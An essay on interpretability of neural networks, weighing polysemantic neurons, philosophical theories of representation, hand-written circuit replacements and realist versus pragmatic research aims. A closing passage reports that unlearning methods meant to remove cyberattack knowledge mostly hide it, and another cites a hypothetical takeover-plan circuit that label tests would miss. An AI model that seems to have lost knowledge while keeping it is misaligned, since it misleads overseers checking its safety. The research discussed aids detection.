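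None of this settles why some neurons respond to several features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and only two features, "French" along (0.71, 0.71) and "question" along (0.71, −0.71). The directions are at right angles, so there is no superposition, but both neurons respond to both features. According to the survey, nobody has measured how much each possible cause contributes to polysemantic neurons in a trained model.

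### Two readings that fit the same record

Jerry Fodor discussed a similar difficulty in the philosophy of mind in the 1980s as the disjunction problem. Suppose someone usually thinks "horse" when they see a horse, but sometimes also when they see a cow on a dark night. If a thought means whatever reliably causes it, this one means "horse or cow on a dark night", and the person isn't mistaken when they think it about the cow. A list of a response's causes doesn't determine whether the response is about everything on the list, only some of it, or a single property its items share.

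The old reading of neuron 4e:55 was a list of objects, and the new one is a shared property. In an invented example, the neuron's activations on four images are 8 for a cat's face, 7 for the front of a car, 6 for the corner of a pool table and 0 for a snail's shell. A researcher who reads the neuron as "cat face or car front" might predict 7.5, 7.5, 0 and 0, which misses the pool table and gives a total squared error of 36.5. A researcher who reads it as "V shape" might predict 7, 7, 7 and 0, with an error of 2. The activations' total squared deviation from their own average is 38.75, so the V reading accounts for about 95% of the variation and the list for about 6%.

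The defender of the list can add pool tables to it. "Cat face, car front or corner of a pool table" also predicts 7, 7, 7 and 0, with the same error of 2. Further study of these four images can't distinguish the longer list from the V shape, however exact the record is.

New images can distinguish the V reading from the list. The V reading predicts that the neuron will respond to V-shaped flames, and IBTimes UK reports that it does. The list doesn't predict this response, so flames have to be added to it. A list that grows with every surprise can't be wrong, because it makes no predictions about new images.

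But "V shape" can become just as vague, since almost any photograph contains a pointed contour somewhere. The claim can be tested only if the researcher decides beforehand how sharp and how large the V must be, and which way up. The most useful test images would be cats and cars without a V, such as a cat curled up with its face hidden. If these images strongly activate the neuron, the V shape explains only part of the neuron's activity, as the revised essay seems roughly to allow.

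Complete access helps greatly here because testing each candidate input takes only one run. A researcher can draw a plain V on a grey background, vary the angle between its arms in five-degree steps, and record the exact activation at each angle.

### Concepts without names

People may also fail to find a neuron's meaning because they lack the concept. A comment in the Alignment Forum discussion *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and examines a direction that tracks the entropy of some physical system. The texts that activate it would look like a jumble to this researcher, even though the direction has a simple meaning. Barez and colleagues allow for such cases by defining a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify in different contexts, whether or not people have a word for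 it.

Cammarata gives several examples of apparent jumbles that turned out to be orderly. In a frontier language model, he found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to seemingly random strings in web addresses and to some Bengali. When he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" again. He concludes that calling a neuron polysemantic is often "more a claim about the observer than the neuron".

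He is right that failing to find a single meaning is weak evidence that there isn't one. But an observer can find a meaning that isn't there. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a 2021 study in which the texts that most strongly activated *random* directions showed a coherent pattern about as often as those for trained neurons. Someone who looks at twenty passages and asks what they have in common will usually think of something, probably more easily if told to expect one central concept.

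A simple blank control for the interpreter, whether a person or a program, is to mix ten of the passages that most strongly activate one neuron with ten from an unrelated neuron and ask for the single concept behind all twenty. If the interpreter gives a confident answer for 60% of such mixtures, a rate of 70% for real neurons means little. Tigges and colleagues included random-direction baselines, which serve a similar purpose.

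### Using a description to predict

The better test of a description is to use it on inputs its author hasn't seen. Tigges and colleagues did this with detection and token-by-token prediction, both of which researchers also use to score labels for autoencoder features. They added input synthesis, in which a language model writes new texts that should activate the neuron and the program then runs them.

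Detection and synthesis reveal opposite errors in a label. Suppose a feature responds only to riverbanks. The label "the word *bank*" is too broad, but it does well at detection. It does badly at synthesis because many of the texts written from it will be about money and won't activate the feature. The label "the banks of the Danube" is too narrow, but it does well at synthesis because every text written from it should activate the feature. Detection exposes this error by including passages about the banks of the Thames, which activate the feature but don't fit the label.

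Neither test is good at finding rare behaviour. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that activates on Colorado and, rarely, on tornadoes. If one in a hundred of the passages that activate it were about tornadoes, a test with 50 active passages would include none of them about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605), and the label "Colorado" would get a perfect score. Even if one tornado passage did turn up, the label would still get at least 98% of the passages right.

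The rare mode matters little if the researcher claims only that the neuron mostly concerns Colorado, but it disproves the claim that the neuron never does anything else. Nanda doubts the whole approach for a similar reason. Hindustan Times reports his worry that researchers may be able to make sense of some of what a neuron does but will struggle to guarantee a complete picture.

### What activates a unit and what it does

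So far, reading a unit has meant finding which inputs activate it. One can also ask how the unit affects the rest of the network, and the answers may differ. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that is active in a passage about password cracking and in one about the Bible. The topics seem unrelated, but in both passages the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". John the Ripper is a password-cracking program, and tradition names John as the author of the fourth Gospel.

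Researchers have mostly relied on automated descriptions of when a neuron is active. The one for this neuron may well be accurate, but it doesn't mention John. Looking at the neuron's outgoing weights immediately explained it, and a better recording of its activity would not have helped.

In *Biosemantics* (1989), the philosopher Ruth Millikan argued that what an inner sign represents depends on how other parts of the organism use it, not on what causes it. A frog snaps at any small dark moving thing, including pellets that an experimenter flicks past it. On her account the frog's signal still means food, because the frog's digestion benefits from the signal only when food is there. Her theory relies on evolutionary history to determine what a use is for, whereas a network has only its training. Her general lesson, that we should look at what uses a signal as well as what causes it, fits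 the John neuron well.

Cammarata has come to a similar view. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as saying that he used to think of neurons as nouns, such as a car or a curve, and now thinks of them "more as control flow", meaning the instructions that decide which part of a program runs next. On this view, the important thing about a neuron is what it lets through and keeps out.

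This makes it harder to say when a neuron has one meaning. The John neuron has at least two meanings if we count by inputs, but one if we count by outputs. Shone and Dunlap's figure of 1% or less concerns outputs, while most of the older evidence for polysemanticity, including the cat and car neuron, concerned inputs, so both can be right. A researcher who wants to know why the model wrote "John" needs to look at the neuron's outputs. One who wants to use the neuron as an alarm for password cracking needs to look at its inputs, since Bible study would also set it off.

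### Replacing a part with code that someone wrote

A stricter test of understanding is to replace the component with a substitute written from the description alone and see whether the network still works. The best-known example, *Curve Circuits* (2021), is also about InceptionV1. Cammarata led the work, in which he, Olah and other colleagues studied a family of neurons that each detect a curve in a particular orientation. The test had four steps.

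1. They read an algorithm off the trained weights. Early layers detect short edges, the next ones join edges into lines and slight curves, and a curve detector adds up the pieces whose orientations follow its arc. Pieces that run against the arc count as evidence against a curve. The same pattern of weights recurs, rotated, for each orientation.
2. They wrote a program that sets the weights of a small network according to this algorithm. No training took place.
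3. They compared the artificial curve detectors with the learned ones, for instance on the curves to which each responds.
4. They put the artificial detectors into InceptionV1 in place of the learned ones. The network regained part of the accuracy that it had lost when they simply removed the curve detectors.

The test is convincing because a person wrote the weights by hand, and they can't contain much that their author didn't know. If gradient descent had trained the substitute to imitate the original, its success would show only that another network can do the same job, and nobody would understand the copy any better than the original.

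The result is easiest to judge as a share of the damage repaired:

share recovered = (*A*ᵣₑₚₗₐ𝒸ₑ𝒹 − *A*ᵣₑₘₒᵥₑ𝒹) / (*A*ₒᵣᵢ𝓰ᵢₙₐₗ − *A*ᵣₑₘₒᵥₑ𝒹)

where each *A* is the network's accuracy. If the original network scores 80%, removing the component lowers the score to 76%, and the substitute brings it back to 79%, then the substitute recovers 3 of the 4 points, or 75%. If removing the component only lowers the score to 79.9%, the share hardly means anything. A substitute that does nothing would be almost as good as the original, and redundant pathways can produce exactly that situation. The denominator has to be large before the ratio says much about the substitute.

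A high share also doesn't show how the component reaches its results. The tiny XOR networks had thousands of circuits and interpretations that gave every correct answer. A hand-written program that replaced such a network could compute XOR by a different method and still match its outputs perfectly. This is less of a concern for the curve detectors, because the researchers took the algorithm from the weights and also copied its intermediate layers.

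The same test would improve on the argument about 4e:55. A researcher could write a V detector, put its output in place of the neuron's activation, and check whether the network still recognises cats and cars as well as before. If it still recognises cars as well but does worse on cats, the neuron was also passing on information about cats that the V detector misses.

The main drawback of coding a neuron's function by hand is the labour. People built the curve detectors for one small family of neurons in a small network, and they worked in early vision, where they had a fair idea of what to expect. It would be hard to write code for a language neuron that Cammarata says tracks the feeling of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. For a neuron like that, a language model's predictions from the written description may be the closest available substitute.

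### Opacity, and three kinds of transparency

People can run a computation without understanding it, and the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave a widely used definition of what they lack. In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), he calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning the steps that matter for justifying or understanding the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

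Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, such as those of the weather, that take too many steps for anyone to follow. A language model is opaque in the same way, because a person with complete access can look up any activation but cannot know them all.

The number of elements is only part of the problem, because the definition also leaves the reader to decide which elements are relevant. A person could know every activation in the toy unit from the opening section, which would make the unit fully transparent if activations are the relevant elements. But if the relevant elements include what the inputs stand for, that person would know nothing important about the unit.

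In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), Kathleen Creel distinguishes three things a person might know about a computer program.

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that the program as a whole carries out, for instance that it sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm, such as which lines do the swapping.
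- Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it actually ran on a certain occasion, including the data it received and the machine it ran on.

Complete access gives researchers fuller run transparency than almost any other science has. They can record the input, every activation and the output, as well as the chip and software if rounding matters.

Structural transparency helps only partly. A researcher can read the program that runs the network, which is often short, and every weight that it uses. This is useful in practice, since the code shows the rescaling step that had distorted Reblitz-Richardson's totals for OLMo-3. But the code and the weights show only that a layer multiplies and adds. To know which multiplications make the model predict "John" as the next word, a researcher first has to know what algorithm they belong to.

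That is functional transparency, and complete access doesn't supply it. Engineers know the training algorithm, gradient descent, but not the algorithm that training produced. Hyperdimensional quotes Olah's remark that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". He presumably meant features that no method has yet picked out, not activations, which anyone with the weights can record.

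In these terms, a complete set of neuron labels would fall between structural and functional transparency. It would resemble a program with a comment beside every line. Good comments help a great deal, but a programmer who has read them all may still not know why the program crashes. Similarly, someone who knows what every transistor does in the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied may still need to know about adders and registers to explain how the chip runs Donkey Kong.

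Cammarata expects the gap to close as labelling proceeds. He compares a network to a crossword, in which every answer restricts the ones that cross it, so understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the part one cares about. Labels can support one another in this way, as when a neuron labelled "France" receives input from neurons labelled "Paris", "baguette" and "French grammar". Wrong answers also restrict their neighbours, though, so solvers can fill a whole corner with answers that fit together but are wrong. A crossword's published solution would reveal the mistake, but a network has no such solution to check against.

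Nanda doubts that even correct labels would be enough. According to Head Topics, he argues that understanding a network requires explaining how its neurons connect into circuits. Hindustan Times gives his deliberately silly example of a neuron for pointed objects that contributes to a plan to take over the world whenever a neuron for socks is also active. Both neurons could pass every test of their labels, and nobody could inspect all of the roughly 47 billion pairs of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Cammarata could reply that the pair must affect later neurons, which would also have labels, but it is hard to say in advance whether a researcher would recognise a plan in those labels.

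### The network's own algorithm, or one that is useful

Someone who reads neuron 4e:55 as a V detector might be making a claim about how InceptionV1 works, or offering a convenient summary that predicts the neuron's activations. The difference matters little for one neuron, but it matters a good deal for a research programme.

The realist aim is for interpretability to find the algorithm that the network carries out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a version of this with their standard of explanatory faithfulness, under which an explanation must match the network's steps as well as its answers. They also require explanations to be falsifiable. Faithfulness helps us choose between two readings of one neuron when they predict different activations, but not between two splits of the same vector. The V shape beat the shorter list for this reason, but it only tied with the longer one until new images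 were added.

Cammarata is a confident realist who thinks a network's neurons and circuits are themselves its legible parts, so researchers can study them directly without first training a second network to untangle them. He also suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but he labels that suggestion highly speculative.

If the aim is pragmatic, researchers should judge a reading by whether it helps them predict and control the model. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* explains part of this aim's appeal. Researchers first looked for one neuron per concept and then for combinations of neurons, but different maps of the same model disagreed, and many gave up on finding one true technique. A pragmatist can accept several maps, as long as each is useful. This is close to van Fraassen's attitude to theories, except that the pragmatist asks for usefulness as well as accuracy.

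An advantage of the pragmatic aim is that researchers can measure success against competing methods. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, did this with neurons chosen by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

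A pragmatist with enough labelled examples should therefore use the classifier to detect harmful text, even if everything said about the neurons is true. The neurons are attractive when examples are scarce, since they need no training. These scores don't measure whether the labels describe what the network is really doing. A detector can work well even if its user misunderstands why, just as people could move heat effectively while believing it was a fluid called caloric.

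The two aims are harder to separate when conditions change. Unlike a summary that merely fits past behaviour, a correct account of the mechanism gives reason to expect that it will hold in a new situation. For example, some developers try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge by further training, then check that it now fails questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap also examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget material about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining neurons helped show how.

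Anyone who judged those models by their answers would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, and would have seemed right until somebody found a way to bring it back. Examining the neurons as well as the answers was useful here, even without a complete account of the network or a settled view of whether each neuron has a single meaning. Shone and Dunlap needed to compare the same neurons before and after the further training, and complete access makes that comparison exact.
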